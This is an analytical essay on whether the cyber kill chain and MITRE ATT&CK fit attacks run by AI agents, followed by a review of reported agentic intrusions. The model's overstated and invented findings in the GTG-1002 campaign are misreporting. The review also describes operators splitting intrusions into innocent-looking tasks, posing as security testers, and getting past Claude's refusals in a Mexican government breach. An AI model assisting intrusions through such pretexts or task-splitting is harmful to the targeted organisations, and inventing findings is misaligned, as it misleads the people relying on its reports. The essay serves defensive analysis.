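# Do Phase-Based Threat Frameworks Still Fit Continuous Autonomous Cyber Operations?

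## What is a phase-based threat framework?

A phase-based threat framework describes a cyberattack as a set of named stages or attacker goals. Security teams use these frameworks to reconstruct intrusions and to decide where their defences need improvement. The two best known are the cyber kill chain, which the defence company Lockheed Martin introduced in 2011, and ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American research non-profit MITRE began in 2013. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a common language for defenders and says its users range from small organisations to some of the largest companies in the United States. AI developers have also based many of their tests for dangerous cyber capabilities on the same stages.

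Both frameworks are based on intrusions that people carried out by hand. AI systems can now scout a network, break into it and change course in one continuous run, so it is unclear how well a description in stages still fits.

### The cyber kill chain

The term "kill chain" is military. American targeting doctrine divides an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and the sequence counts as a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, applied the idea to computer intrusions. Their concern was the "advanced persistent threat": a well-resourced group that spends years trying to get at the same economic or military secrets. They faulted the usual response to intrusions for starting only after the break-in, and for treating every break-in as the result of a flaw that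 someone could fix. In its place they proposed a model of seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets, for example by collecting e-mail addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs malicious code into something deliverable, such as an office document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, most often as an e-mail attachment, through a website or on a USB stick.
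4. Exploitation: the code runs on the victim's machine, usually by way of a software flaw.
5. Installation: the code leaves a backdoor, so that the attacker can return.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine connects to a server from which the attacker can direct it.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, typically copying data out.

The defensive argument is that an attacker has to pass through every stage in order, so blocking any one of them stops the attempt. In the authors' words, "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary."

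Blocking one attempt offers little protection by itself against the attackers Hutchins and colleagues were writing about, who would try again the next day. They argue that attackers reuse software, servers and habits because new tools for every attempt are expensive. If defenders work out all seven stages of an attempt, including those a blocked attack never reached, they can look for each reused element the next time, and the attacker has to replace all of them to get through.

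Their case study begins on 3 March 2009, when five Lockheed Martin employees received an e-mail about an aerospace conference. Its malicious attachment exploited a flaw that the software's maker knew about but had not yet patched. A similar e-mail followed a day later. A third, on 23 March, came from a new sender, went to new recipients, and used a different type of file to exploit a flaw that neither the software's maker nor the defenders had known about. This should have worked by the usual standards of the time, but the sender had connected through the same internet address as on 4 March, and the backdoor was identical to the earlier ones. The defenders blocked the e-mail at delivery, and none of the three attempts reached the seventh stage. This is one company's account of one attacker, chosen to illustrate a method, so it is evidence that the reasoning can work but little evidence of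 how often it does.

The argument that defenders gain the advantage also assumes that they put countermeasures in place faster than the attacker changes methods. In the 2009 case, they had nineteen days between the second e-mail and the third. The attackers in the paper adjust between attempts, after seeing whether the last one succeeded. None of the worked examples shows an attacker changing several stages during an attempt.

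### ATT&CK

ATT&CK grew out of a MITRE research project in which one team imitated known attackers on a live part of MITRE's own network, with about 250 machines, while another team tried to detect them. The teams needed a shared vocabulary for what intruders do once they are inside. *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics* (Strom, Battaglia et al., 2017) explains that MITRE expanded the three stages of the attack lifecycle that follow the break-in into ten categories. The paper credits the lifecycle to Lockheed Martin. ATT&CK therefore began as a more detailed version of the end of the kill chain, and MITRE added the preparation and the break-in later.

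Those categories are ATT&CK's tactics. A tactic is the goal an attacker pursues with an action, and a technique is a general way of reaching that goal. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes tactics as the "why" and techniques as the "how". For example, an attacker whose tactic is to obtain account names and passwords might use the technique of extracting them from the operating system of a compromised computer. Many techniques have sub-techniques, which describe more specific versions of the same behaviour.

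MITRE lists 15 tactics for enterprise networks, meaning company computers and cloud services. Three of them cover gathering information (Reconnaissance), obtaining the means for an operation (Resource Development) and getting into the network (Initial Access). Once inside, attackers may run malicious code (Execution), keep a foothold (Persistence), gain higher permissions (Privilege Escalation), steal passwords (Credential Access), study the surroundings (Discovery) and move to other machines (Lateral Movement). They may also hide from defenders (Stealth) or break the defenders' tools (Defense Impairment). Command and Control means roughly what it does in the kill chain. The remaining tactics are gathering data (Collection), stealing it (Exfiltration), and manipulating or destroying systems and data (Impact).

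Version 20 of the catalogue, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under those 15 tactics, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. It also has entries on 178 attacker groups and 57 campaigns. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics. The technique counts understate the growth, because MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020 partly to reduce the number of techniques.

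MITRE bases the entries in its ATT&CK catalogue mainly on public reports of intrusions, according to its design paper, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018; revised 2020). It does not accept leaked or classified material as a basis for its entries on attackers. It does include some methods that security researchers have published and that attackers seem likely to adopt, even if nobody has yet reported an attacker using them. Relying on real incidents keeps the catalogue from filling up with theoretical attacks that nobody attempts. However, it also makes the catalogue dependent on what victims and security companies disclose, and the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, according to the paper.

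Labels in ATT&CK record an intruder's purpose as well as the action. Strom and colleagues put deleting files to cover tracks and deleting files to cripple the victim under different tactics, though both may have the same effect on the disk. An analyst who sees only the deletion therefore cannot classify it, and usually the only way to learn the intruder's purpose is to look at what happened before and after.

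### Agents and continuous operation

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, receives the results and selects its next action. A language model becomes an agent through scaffolding, the software around it that provides tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to get them from Lisbon to Warsaw during a rail strike, and the scaffolding gives the agent a timetable search, a payment card and a place to keep notes. The agent looks up trains and buys a ticket to Madrid. While the traveller is on board, it finds that the onward train is no longer running, searches again, compares a bus with a flight, books the bus, and changes the hotel because the bus arrives late. A travel agency might have split this work into planning, booking and travel, finishing each stage before starting the next, but the agent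 moves back and forth between them. Any single act is still easy to label as a search or a booking, but the end of the planning stage is much harder to identify because the agent kept planning until the traveller reached Warsaw.

In a continuous cyber operation, agents move back and forth between scouting, acting and adapting, and no person decides when a stage ends. Hutchins and colleagues were mainly concerned with "manually operated" intrusions, in which a person has hands on the keyboard from the sixth stage onwards. They thought antivirus technology had already considerably reduced the risk from automated attacks, by which they meant viruses and worms. They did not consider an attacker like an agent, which runs by itself as a worm does but can also change its approach when something fails, as their human intruders did.

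### Order, separability and coverage

Whether phase-based frameworks suit such an operation depends on which of three assumptions a user takes them to involve. The first is order, meaning that stages follow one another. The second is separability, meaning that a defender or tester can watch or measure each stage alone. The third is coverage, meaning that everything that matters has a label. The kill chain and ATT&CK depend on each assumption to different degrees, and what ATT&CK's developers claim differs from what its format leads users to assume.

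Order is essential to the kill chain. Attackers can act on their objectives "only now, after progressing through the first six phases", as Hutchins and colleagues define the final stage, and without that requirement the claim that one block stops the attack would fall. Order also supports an inference that analysts use in practice: on detecting an intrusion at one stage, they can take it that the earlier stages have already succeeded, and go back to look for traces of them. (Critics asked whether human intruders really kept to the sequence well before AI agents came along.)

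ATT&CK makes no such claim. In a comparison with the kill chain, MITRE calls ATT&CK's tactics "unordered" and adds that a single intrusion may not include all of them, because an attacker's goals change along the way. The design paper by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues is less explicit. It introduces ATT&CK as reflecting the phases of an attack lifecycle, and it separates Collection from Exfiltration partly because attackers may gather data at one time and remove it at another. But it never requires one tactic to come before another. It treats tactics as tags, and a technique can carry several. It also describes Execution as accompanying both the first entry and later moves to other machines, so the same tactic can recur throughout an operation. Strom and colleagues come closer still to describing an agent's loop in their 2017 report, where an attacker who has broken in constantly chooses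 the next technique based on what the previous ones revealed.

MITRE's list of ATT&CK tactics starts with Reconnaissance and ends with Impact, so a newcomer could easily misread it as a timeline. Showing that agents do not move through the tactics in that order refutes only this misreading, not MITRE's own account of ATT&CK.

It is harder to say whether the kill chain paper treats the stages as separable. It relies on separability for measurement. Hutchins and colleagues set out a grid with the seven stages as rows and six kinds of defensive action as columns, including detecting, denying and deceiving, so that an organisation can see which stages it has no defences for. They also chart three attempts from one campaign over seven months, marking whether the defenders could detect the attacker, block the attacker or do neither at each stage. This works if a defence at one stage keeps its value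 whatever happens at the others. Yet Hutchins and colleagues did not want anyone to study stages in isolation. The 2009 success came from comparing whole attempts, and it depended on the link between a new flaw at one stage and an old backdoor at the next.

ATT&CK's format makes it easy to treat techniques as separable. It lists 227 techniques that organisations can tick off, and they do ask how many they can detect. Strom and colleagues warn in the design paper that ATT&CK is not a checklist and that covering every technique is "unrealistic". Apart from the workload, many techniques consist of things that administrators do every day, such as looking up a computer's network settings or logging in with a valid account, and an alarm on each instance would overwhelm analysts. Analysts can recognise an ordinary action as part of an attack by its connection with other actions. The 2017 report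 had already said that techniques should not be viewed in isolation.

Judging by MITRE's later work, the warning seems to have had limited effect. Cunningham and Robbins (2026) write in *Attack Flow* that defenders "too often" work through an incident one technique at a time, and that a list of techniques does not show what made the next step possible or where someone could have interrupted it. The tool they describe lets analysts draw an intrusion as a connected sequence of actions, conditions and decision points. MITRE has also reorganised the detection guidance in ATT&CK. Beard (2025) reported in *MITRE plans to restructure threat detection taxonomy in ATT&CK framework update* that the aim was to let users connect the parts of a possible chain of behaviour. In a University of Southampton thesis, Maidens finds a persistent lack of openly available data on the order in which real attackers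 use tactics and techniques, although such sequences are more informative to an analyst than a bare list. There is therefore little public data on human attackers to compare with the sequences that agents produce.

Coverage here means the assumption that a framework's labels include everything that matters about an attack. Defenders also use the word for the share of ATT&CK's techniques that they can detect or block. The kill chain makes the assumption in a broad form, since Hutchins and colleagues present its seven stages as the essence of an intrusion. They add, though, that they developed the model for espionage and that intrusions may belong to a wider class of problems. Few actions fall outside such broad stages, but the stages omit detail because everything an intruder does after gaining control falls into the last one, including moves to further machines that may start the whole process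 again.

Strom and colleagues stated in 2017 that ATT&CK does not claim to list all possible techniques. Even the list of tactics has needed additions and revisions, although the design paper describes tactics as fairly stable because attackers' goals rarely change. Until 2019 ATT&CK focused on information theft and had no tactic for destroying data or disrupting systems. MITRE added Impact after a rise in targeted ransomware and data-wiping attacks. In April 2026 it split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. The October release added techniques that involve AI.

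These revisions suggest that MITRE can add a missing action or goal to the catalogue, with some delay, once enough people have reported it. An agent that used only familiar techniques would pose a different problem, because the catalogue would already have a label for each action but could still lack one for orchestration. Orchestration means deciding which actions to take, in what order, and how to combine them into one operation.

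## Did intrusions run by people ever follow the stages in order?

Some intrusions run by people did follow the stages in order, at least up to the break-in. The e-mail attacks that Lockheed Martin's defenders caught in 2009 fit the kill chain well as far as they went. Once inside a network, though, intruders tended to move around in ways that didn't fit a linear sequence, and security practitioners complained about this years before AI agents could carry out attacks. Because human attackers already fit the model poorly, the poor fit is not evidence that agents have changed how intrusions work. Nobody can say precisely how poor the fit was, because so little data on the order of attackers' actions is public. Most of the evidence is the judgement of people who investigate intrusions or simulate them for clients.

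### Criticisms of the kill chain

Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, objected that the model's first six stages all concern getting in, which takes relatively little time, while the seventh, which can last for months and involve "thousands of small steps", has only one label. Engel also thought the model focused too much on malware. It offers little against an employee who abuses legitimate access, or an outsider who logs in remotely and installs nothing. He feared that security teams who thought in these stages would keep concentrating on the network's perimeter and neglect intruders who had already crossed it.

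Engel had a commercial interest, since he co-founded a behavioural analytics company and recommended software that detects changes in behaviour. His point about proportion still holds. His claim that defenders can do nothing about the first three stages is weaker, because Lockheed Martin's defenders had blocked the last of the 2009 e-mails at delivery, the third stage.

Other critics gave examples of attackers skipping stages. The security company Recorded Future notes that many e-mail attacks need no exploitation stage, because the victim opens a document and lets the code inside it run. This may be a matter of labelling, since the 2011 paper treats a software flaw as the usual but not the only way to get code to run. Magonia's *Operationalizing Mandiant's Attack Lifecycle, the Kill Chain, MITRE's ATT&CK*, a practitioner's guide, similarly questions whether the installation stage applies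 when there is no malware. Microsoft says more generally that attackers "don't always follow every stage".

Skipping a stage is a smaller problem for the kill chain than repeating one. If an attacker skips installation, the remaining stages can still come in order, and the defender loses one chance to intervene. But if an attacker already inside the network goes back to scouting, an analyst who detects it can't tell whether the intrusion has just begun or has been under way for weeks.

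### How its defenders replied

Mason (2014) answered Engel two weeks later in *Leveraging The Kill Chain For Awesome*. Mason, who ran incident response at another security company, called the critics "technically correct" but argued that the model was still useful. He recommended using the stages to look for gaps in a team's defences, as the 2011 paper had, and also to structure reviews after an incident and explain attacks to executives. He added that teams can adapt the model, for instance by dividing the seventh stage into smaller steps.

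Mason thus concedes most of the point about order. The uses Mason describes require a set of headings, but they would work just as well if the attacker had gone through the headings in a different order. Letting every team add steps and reinterpret the existing ones also makes it hard to name an intrusion that the model would not fit.

A report for a US Senate committee on the 2013 data breach at the retailer Target is a frequent example of the kill chain at work. The report described the breach in kill chain stages, but it did so after the fact, as a post on the BreachExchange mailing list acknowledges. Investigators who know how an intrusion ended can leave out whatever led nowhere, so an orderly account is weak evidence that the attack itself was orderly. The Magonia guide uses the linear kill chain for this kind of review, but favors a different model while an investigation is still going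 on. Muller (2024), in *Cybersecurity in practice*, argues more broadly that the kill chain shapes both what practitioners do and how they construct threats. If so, some of the apparent order in incident reports may come from the people who wrote them.

A more recent defence deals with order directly. According to Howard (2026), in *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead*, mature attacker groups string together 20 to 60 techniques in a campaign and run the same playbook against one victim after another. A group that gets round the defences at step 29 still faces the defences at steps 30 to 60. This argument can tolerate some going back and forth, because an intruder who returns to step 20 still has the later steps ahead. Howard admits that the approach was until recently too expensive for all but large organisations, and expects AI tools to make it affordable. (Howard advises one of the companies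 whose tools the essay praises.)

Eric Hutchins, the lead author of the 2011 paper, also still uses phases. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposed a new phase-based model for malicious online operations more broadly. Reporting on their work, SecurityWeek observed that earlier attempts at a better kill chain had mostly disappointed because there are many kinds of attackers and targets but "just one kill chain".

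### Adding loops to the chain

Several security companies kept the stages but changed how they were arranged. Mandiant, an incident-response company, includes a loop in the middle of its attack life cycle. After gaining a foothold, the intruder obtains higher permissions, studies the network, moves to another machine and secures access there, then repeats these steps until able to complete the mission.

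At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, Malone, in *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency*, proposed two further chains to follow the original one. An "internal kill chain" takes the intruder from the first compromised machine to the systems that matter, and a "target manipulation kill chain" covers what the intruder does to those systems. Malone, who simulated attacks for companies, also estimated how long each step takes:

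| Step after the break-in | Time required |
|---|---|
| Study the internal network | 1 to 2 weeks or more |
| Break into other internal systems | 2 days |
| Gain high-level permissions | 1 to 3 days |
| Move into restricted parts of the network | 4 hours |
| Study the target system | 1 week to 3 months |
| Get into the target system | 1 hour |
| Prepare malware for that system | 1 week to 3 months |
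| Install it | 1 hour |
| Activate it | 1 second |

These are one practitioner's estimates for sophisticated attacks. They total from three and a half weeks to more than six months, nearly all of it spent studying and preparing. Malone evidently had doubts about a linear sequence too, since the same slides include a spiral and a branching tree as alternatives.

The Unified Kill Chain brought many of these corrections together. Paul Pols developed it in a master's thesis, "Modeling Fancy Bear Attacks", according to *Paul Pols*, his speaker biography for the BSidesLV security conference. (Fancy Bear is a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.) Pols published the model in 2017 with the security company Fox-IT and Leiden University. It combines the kill chain with ATT&CK's tactics into 18 phases in three groups: getting in, moving through the network, and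 acting on the objective. Attackers may skip, repeat or reorder phases. This flexibility lets the model describe far more intrusions than the original kill chain, but makes it less useful for predicting what an intruder will do next.

### From stages to graphs

The Diamond Model starts from single events instead of a list of stages. In each event, as Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, define it, an attacker uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. (These four elements form the corners of the diamond.) Analysts then connect events into an "activity thread", which is a directed graph: a set of points with arrows between them. An arrow runs from event *x* to event *y* only if *x* came directly before *y* and the attacker carried out *y* because of *x*. Each arrow has a label with four entries:

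- how confident the analyst is that *x* led to *y*;
- whether *y* required *x*, or *x* was one of several possible routes to it;
- whether the link is a hypothesis or has evidence behind it;
- what *x* provided that *y* needed, such as an address or a means of access.

Caltagirone and colleagues keep phases in their model and take it as an axiom that every malicious activity has at least two, which the attacker must complete in succession. But they knew of no evidence that any one set of phases fits all malicious activity, and they thought the number of competing lists suggested that none does. A phase can contain several events, and the arrows between events can go "backwards" when an attacker works iteratively. In their example, an intruder who controls a computer at one company uses it to search for another victim, so an arrow leads from late in the first attack to the reconnaissance for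 the next.

The arrows show that "order" can mean two different things. One is that some steps depend on others. An intruder, whether a person or software, cannot use a password before obtaining it. The other is that whole stages happen in sequence, with all the scouting before all the breaking in. The first does not imply the second, and the kill chain's claim that one block stops an attack needs only the first. A defender who blocks a step every time will stop the attack if every route to the goal passes through that step, however often the attacker doubles back, but blocking it may achieve very little if the attacker can go around it.

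Security researchers were drawing such routes long before 2011. Bruce Schneier introduced attack trees in 1999, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. Some branches are alternatives, and others must succeed together. Attack graphs grew out of these trees and attempt to list every path an attacker could take through a particular network. Caltagirone and colleagues report that these graphs were difficult to scale up until 2005 and have improved since. They recommend laying activity threads, which show the paths attackers took, over attack graphs to see which of the possible routes attackers prefer.

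A graph can still have fixed stages. *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling*, a 2020 workshop paper, describes an earlier graph with five stages, from reconnaissance to damage. The graph's developers used it to look for the weakest link, based on how long an attacker would need.

### Attack Flow, and an example in letters

MITRE's Attack Flow links ATT&CK techniques roughly as activity threads link events. A list of techniques leaves out those links. Suppose, for example, that two operations use the same four techniques, A, B, C and D, and that D achieves the attacker's goal.

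Operation 1: A → B → C → D

Operation 2: A → B → A → C → B → A → C → D

A table of techniques records whether each one occurred:

| Technique | Operation 1 | Operation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes |
| C | yes | yes |
| D | yes | yes |

The two columns are identical. Counting how often each technique appears would help a little, since Operation 2 uses A three times and B and C twice each. But an operation that ran A → A → A → B → B → C → C → D would have the same counts without going back. A flow diagram with a separate box for each action distinguishes all three. Operation 1 has three arrows, all pointing forwards, while Operation 2 has seven, three of which lead back to an earlier technique.

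The difference matters to a defender. Suppose D is impossible without C, and the defender blocks C the first time but not afterwards. Operation 1 ends there if its attacker has no other plan. The attacker in Operation 2 goes back to B and A, tries C again and reaches D. Someone reading only a list of the techniques couldn't tell that a single block stopped Operation 1 but not Operation 2.

MITRE's own material includes loops of this kind. The example campaign in *Purple Teaming with Attack Flow*, a set of MITRE Engenuity training slides, has an "Iterative Cycle". The slides recommend concentrating defences on the start of the flow and on chokepoints, which are actions shared by many routes.

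Drawing a flow takes more evidence than filling in a table because the analyst has to establish what led to what. Version 4, which Cunningham and Robbins announced in July 2026, uses AI to draft a flow from a written report. It also has a machine-learning model that suggests techniques the analyst may have missed, based on which techniques tend to occur together in threat reports and detection data. Cunningham and Robbins tell analysts to check the result against the source material, which seems wise because suggestions based on past intrusions could make an unfamiliar operation look more familiar than it was.

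### What agents could add

Loops, skipped stages and multiple routes to a goal would not be new with agents, but their speed could be. Malone's slides define success for the defender as detecting and removing an intruder before the intruder achieves the objective. If an agent did the weeks of studying and preparing in a few hours, defenders who need several days to respond would fail, even if the agent followed Malone's steps in order.

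Agents could also go back far more often, because each return takes a person time and patience, while an agent can easily try again. If a defence stops nine attempts in ten, an intruder has a 10% chance of getting through on one attempt and about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The attempts may well not be independent, though. An agent that repeats the same mistake gains nothing from trying again, while one that learns from each failure has a better than 65% chance.

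A small team of people can follow only a few leads at once. But if several agents scouted one part of a network while others copied data from another, no single stage would describe the whole operation. An activity thread could still record the operation, because one event can have several arrows leading out of it.

Finally, people sleep, wait for instructions and pass work to colleagues. When one person breaks in and another takes over, the boundary between the two stages matches a real handover, and the pause gives defenders time to notice the intrusion. An agent may not need a handover. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes OpenClaw, an AI agent, as able to make decisions and complete tasks "without continuous human oversight". This describes the software's general abilities, and incident records would be needed to establish whether attackers have run whole intrusions this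 way.

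## What have AI agents done in real intrusions?

AI agents have done most of the hands-on work in several real intrusions, from scouting networks to sorting stolen data. In the campaign with the fullest public account, people still chose the targets and decided when the agents could move to the next stage, so the operation was not continuous. Reports from October and November 2026 describe attacks that come closer to continuous operation. Nearly all of these accounts come from AI developers and security companies, and victims rarely publish their logs.

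### An espionage campaign with approvals

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

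The attackers had built scaffolding that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and passed them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms testing defences. The agents scouted networks, found weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. After a break-in, they tried stolen passwords, moved to further machines and sorted the data they found by its likely intelligence value. They worked on several targets at once and, at peak, performed several operations a second.

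People picked the targets and approved the move from scouting to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to reach other machines, and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the agents worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes.

Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but doesn't define a unit of work. Measured by time, the human share in the two examples would be between 1% and 14%. Neither percentage measures how much control people had, because a person who spends two minutes on an approval decision can stop the intrusion by refusing.

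The intrusions mostly followed the usual order, only faster. According to Anthropic, the attackers' software managed the transitions between phases, and people approved the most important ones. The phases were therefore part of how the operation ran, not just headings Anthropic added afterward. The software adapted its later requests to what the agents had already found, and the agents scouted again once they were inside a network, but people who broke into networks by hand also worked this way.

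The model also made mistakes that slowed the campaign. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check every result. These errors probably caused some extra backtracking, since an operation that proceeds with a false password has to go back and find a real one.

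### A chatbot's plans and a month in Mexican networks

The Israeli company Gambit Security uncovered a breach of Mexican government bodies in which attackers used Claude for about a month. According to VentureBeat, which drew on Gambit's findings and Bloomberg's reporting, they took 150 gigabytes of data from the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments and other bodies. The stolen data included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. That number is well above Mexico's population, so it cannot be a count of living taxpayers.

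Claude refused to help at first, but the attackers got past the refusals. According to Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, Claude then produced thousands of reports with plans for which internal targets "the human operator" should attack next and which credentials to use. When Claude got stuck, the attackers asked OpenAI's ChatGPT how to move further through the networks.

VentureBeat does not specify how many of the actions Claude carried out itself. People evidently decided which advice to follow and when to try another company's model, so "AI-assisted" seems a fair description.

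Even so, the attack was less orderly than GTG-1002's. The attackers kept asking Claude where else they could find government identities and which other systems to target, so they were still scouting well after they had broken in. A person with a chatbot can mix up the stages as thoroughly as an agent can. GTG-1002's agents were more independent but moved through the stages in a clearer order, because their operators had built approvals into the process.

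### Google's reports

Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a more automated theft in September 2026. The attacker, who was probably after money, first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to set up several agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the operation compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. That time included planning and building the operation, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

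The agents searched for weaknesses and fixed technical problems as they came up, without an operator. A person had already made the main decisions in the instructions. As far as the two accounts show, the agents repeated one short cycle of searching and collecting across many victims. The steps again followed their usual order, but faster, although fixing problems along the way required some adaptation. Stealing credentials in bulk is also easier for an agent than working through one organisation's network for weeks, because the agent can give up on a difficult victim and try the next.

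As of the September edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covered the second quarter of the year, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets. One suspected Chinese espionage group had tried to design such a system with Google's Gemini model but got no further. On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) published advice for defenders on agentic attack frameworks, which referred to "highly-automated intrusions" that had already happened. The November edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

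The November findings concern a system that Google's researchers found on an exposed server. It examined software updates to work out which flaws they fixed, created attacks on computers that had not yet been updated, and tried those attacks without a hacker directing each step. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that some of the AI-made attacks failed and that Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google attributes the system to Russian-speaking hackers and considers this the first fully automated cyberattack.

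Google used two different descriptions of how much people were involved. Its public statement described AI systems that find a flaw and build an attack for it, "all without human involvement". Its analysts placed the threat at "Stage 5", at which AI carries out several stages of an attack and at least one human operator takes part, as Mancini (2026) reports in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*. The two are compatible if the statement covers only the work up to the break-in and the analysts had the whole operation in mind. (Mancini also mentions the breach of the start-up Hugging Face in July 2026, but describes it as the work of rogue OpenAI models, not of an attacker using them.)

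The part that ran unattended matched the first four stages of the kill chain, in order: studying an update, preparing an attack, sending it and getting it to run. The server also held stolen data and tools for searching networks after a break-in. Matthews does not establish whether the agents or a person used those tools, and human attackers had always departed most from the kill chain after breaking in.

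### One operator and more than 200 targets

The clearest account of agents mixing stages comes from the security company CrowdStrike. On 29 October 2026, it reported that a Chinese state-backed group it calls Vapor Panda had used a freely available system of agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The activity it described began on 17 October and covered 11 days. Kapko (2026) reports in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* that the agents pursued several routes of attack at once and could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour. CrowdStrike had typically seen people at a keyboard issue up to 40 an hour.

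Summarizing CrowdStrike's findings, Trent (2026) reports that a main agent directed others that made plans or carried them out, and that all of them used a shared graph of facts, findings and goals. When one route failed, they made a new plan. Vapor Panda's software maintained its graph during the intrusion, whereas analysts graph an intrusion as an activity thread afterward.

A human operator sometimes sent the agents written instructions. In one case, the agents were already inside a pharmaceutical company's network when the operator told them to look for computers with less monitoring, which took the operation back to scouting. At other times, the agents changed course by themselves after a failure. Still, Trent also describes each intrusion as following a familiar order, from first access to study of the compromised machine and then to movement through the network. A phase-based account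 would capture that order but miss the changes of course.

If 1,500 commands an hour was the total for the campaign, an even spread over 200 targets would leave fewer than eight an hour for each, which is less than one person at a keyboard can manage against a single target. The main gain would then be the number of organisations one operator could attack at once. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, told Kapko that the attacks showed nothing new apart from speed and scale.

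It is unclear how many of its targets Vapor Panda broke into. CrowdStrike's figure of about 70%, or roughly 140 organisations, combines confirmed break-ins with cases it held with only moderate confidence. According to Trent, CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations. That count is a better guide to how often anyone has seen these agents work inside a network, though the larger figure may turn out to be right.

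The FBI (2026) warned in an alert on 13 November that other attackers had been using the same system since at least August 2026. The incidents include attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed personal information on about 67,000 people. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, with little human input after someone had set the objective. Malone's estimates from 2016 allowed at least ten days for studying a network, breaking into further machines and gaining high-level permissions. The comparison is rough, because Malone's estimates were for sophisticated attacks and the FBI's figure describes the fastest cases.

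Criminals had also become much faster, with or without agents. In its 2026 annual report, CrowdStrike said criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first foothold to another machine, according to VentureBeat.

### Less skilled attackers

A week before the Vapor Panda report, CrowdStrike described four groups of attackers whose agents made decisions and executed commands. Two of the groups used sophisticated scaffolding. The other two used something simpler and still broke into "numerous organizations", as Geller (2026) reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*. CrowdStrike concluded that the token budget is a bigger obstacle than engineering to running such a campaign on a large scale. This budget is the amount of text, measured in short pieces called tokens, that a model may read and write during an attempt, and attackers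 have to pay for it or steal it. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, planning alone took about 1.4 billion tokens of input, according to Trent.

CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become far more dangerous over the next year. The FBI warns that people with minimal expertise can now run complex attacks on many targets. This is plausible, but simple scaffolding does not prove that the attacker lacked skill. An experienced group may prefer it because it works and takes little effort to build. The reports do not measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI system than with the other means available. Measuring it would require comparing these attackers with similar ones who had no agents.

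If the forecast is right, agents could make some intrusions look more orderly. A novice who gives an agent a goal and accepts whatever it does has no habits for an analyst to recognise, and may leave the order of the steps entirely to the software. If many novices use the same software, their intrusions may be more alike than those of experienced attackers.

### AI-assisted or autonomous?

There is a good case for calling all of these operations AI-assisted and treating the agent as a better tool used by a human attacker. People built or obtained the scaffolding, wanted something from the victims and, in most cases, chose the victims. GTG-1002's operators had to check their agents' claims, and Trent considers the operator "still essential" to Vapor Panda's campaign. High speed is poor evidence of autonomy, since worms were spreading between computers without supervision long before language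 models existed.

By contrast, Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* argues that GTG-1002 went beyond AI assistance. Irregular, which sells simulations of such attacks to AI developers and other organisations, uses "AI-assisted" only for operations in which people paste in an error message or ask for help with a script. GTG-1002's operators set objectives and rough limits, and the system did the rest. Irregular concedes that checking the model's false claims slowed the campaign and remains a practical barrier to running operations without people.

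Even the approvals may have given people less control than it seems. After the agents had worked for hours, GTG-1002's operators typically spent a few minutes reviewing the findings and recommendations the agents had written. An operator who reads only an agent's summary chooses among options the agent has selected. Anthropic's account shows that operators could withhold approval, but not how often they did.

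Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several decisions. An operation can be autonomous in its individual actions while a person chooses the targets or controls each change of stage:

| Operation | Who chose the targets? | Who chose individual actions? | Who decided to start a new stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | Mostly agents | People, at the main transitions |
| Mexican breach | People, with Claude's advice | Unclear, but Claude wrote plans | People |
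| Credential theft that Google reported in September | Unclear | Agents, within written instructions | Set in advance by the instructions |
| Vapor Panda | People | Mostly agents | Agents, with people stepping in |
| Update-based attacks that Google reported in November | Probably people | Agents | Agents up to the break-in, unclear afterwards |

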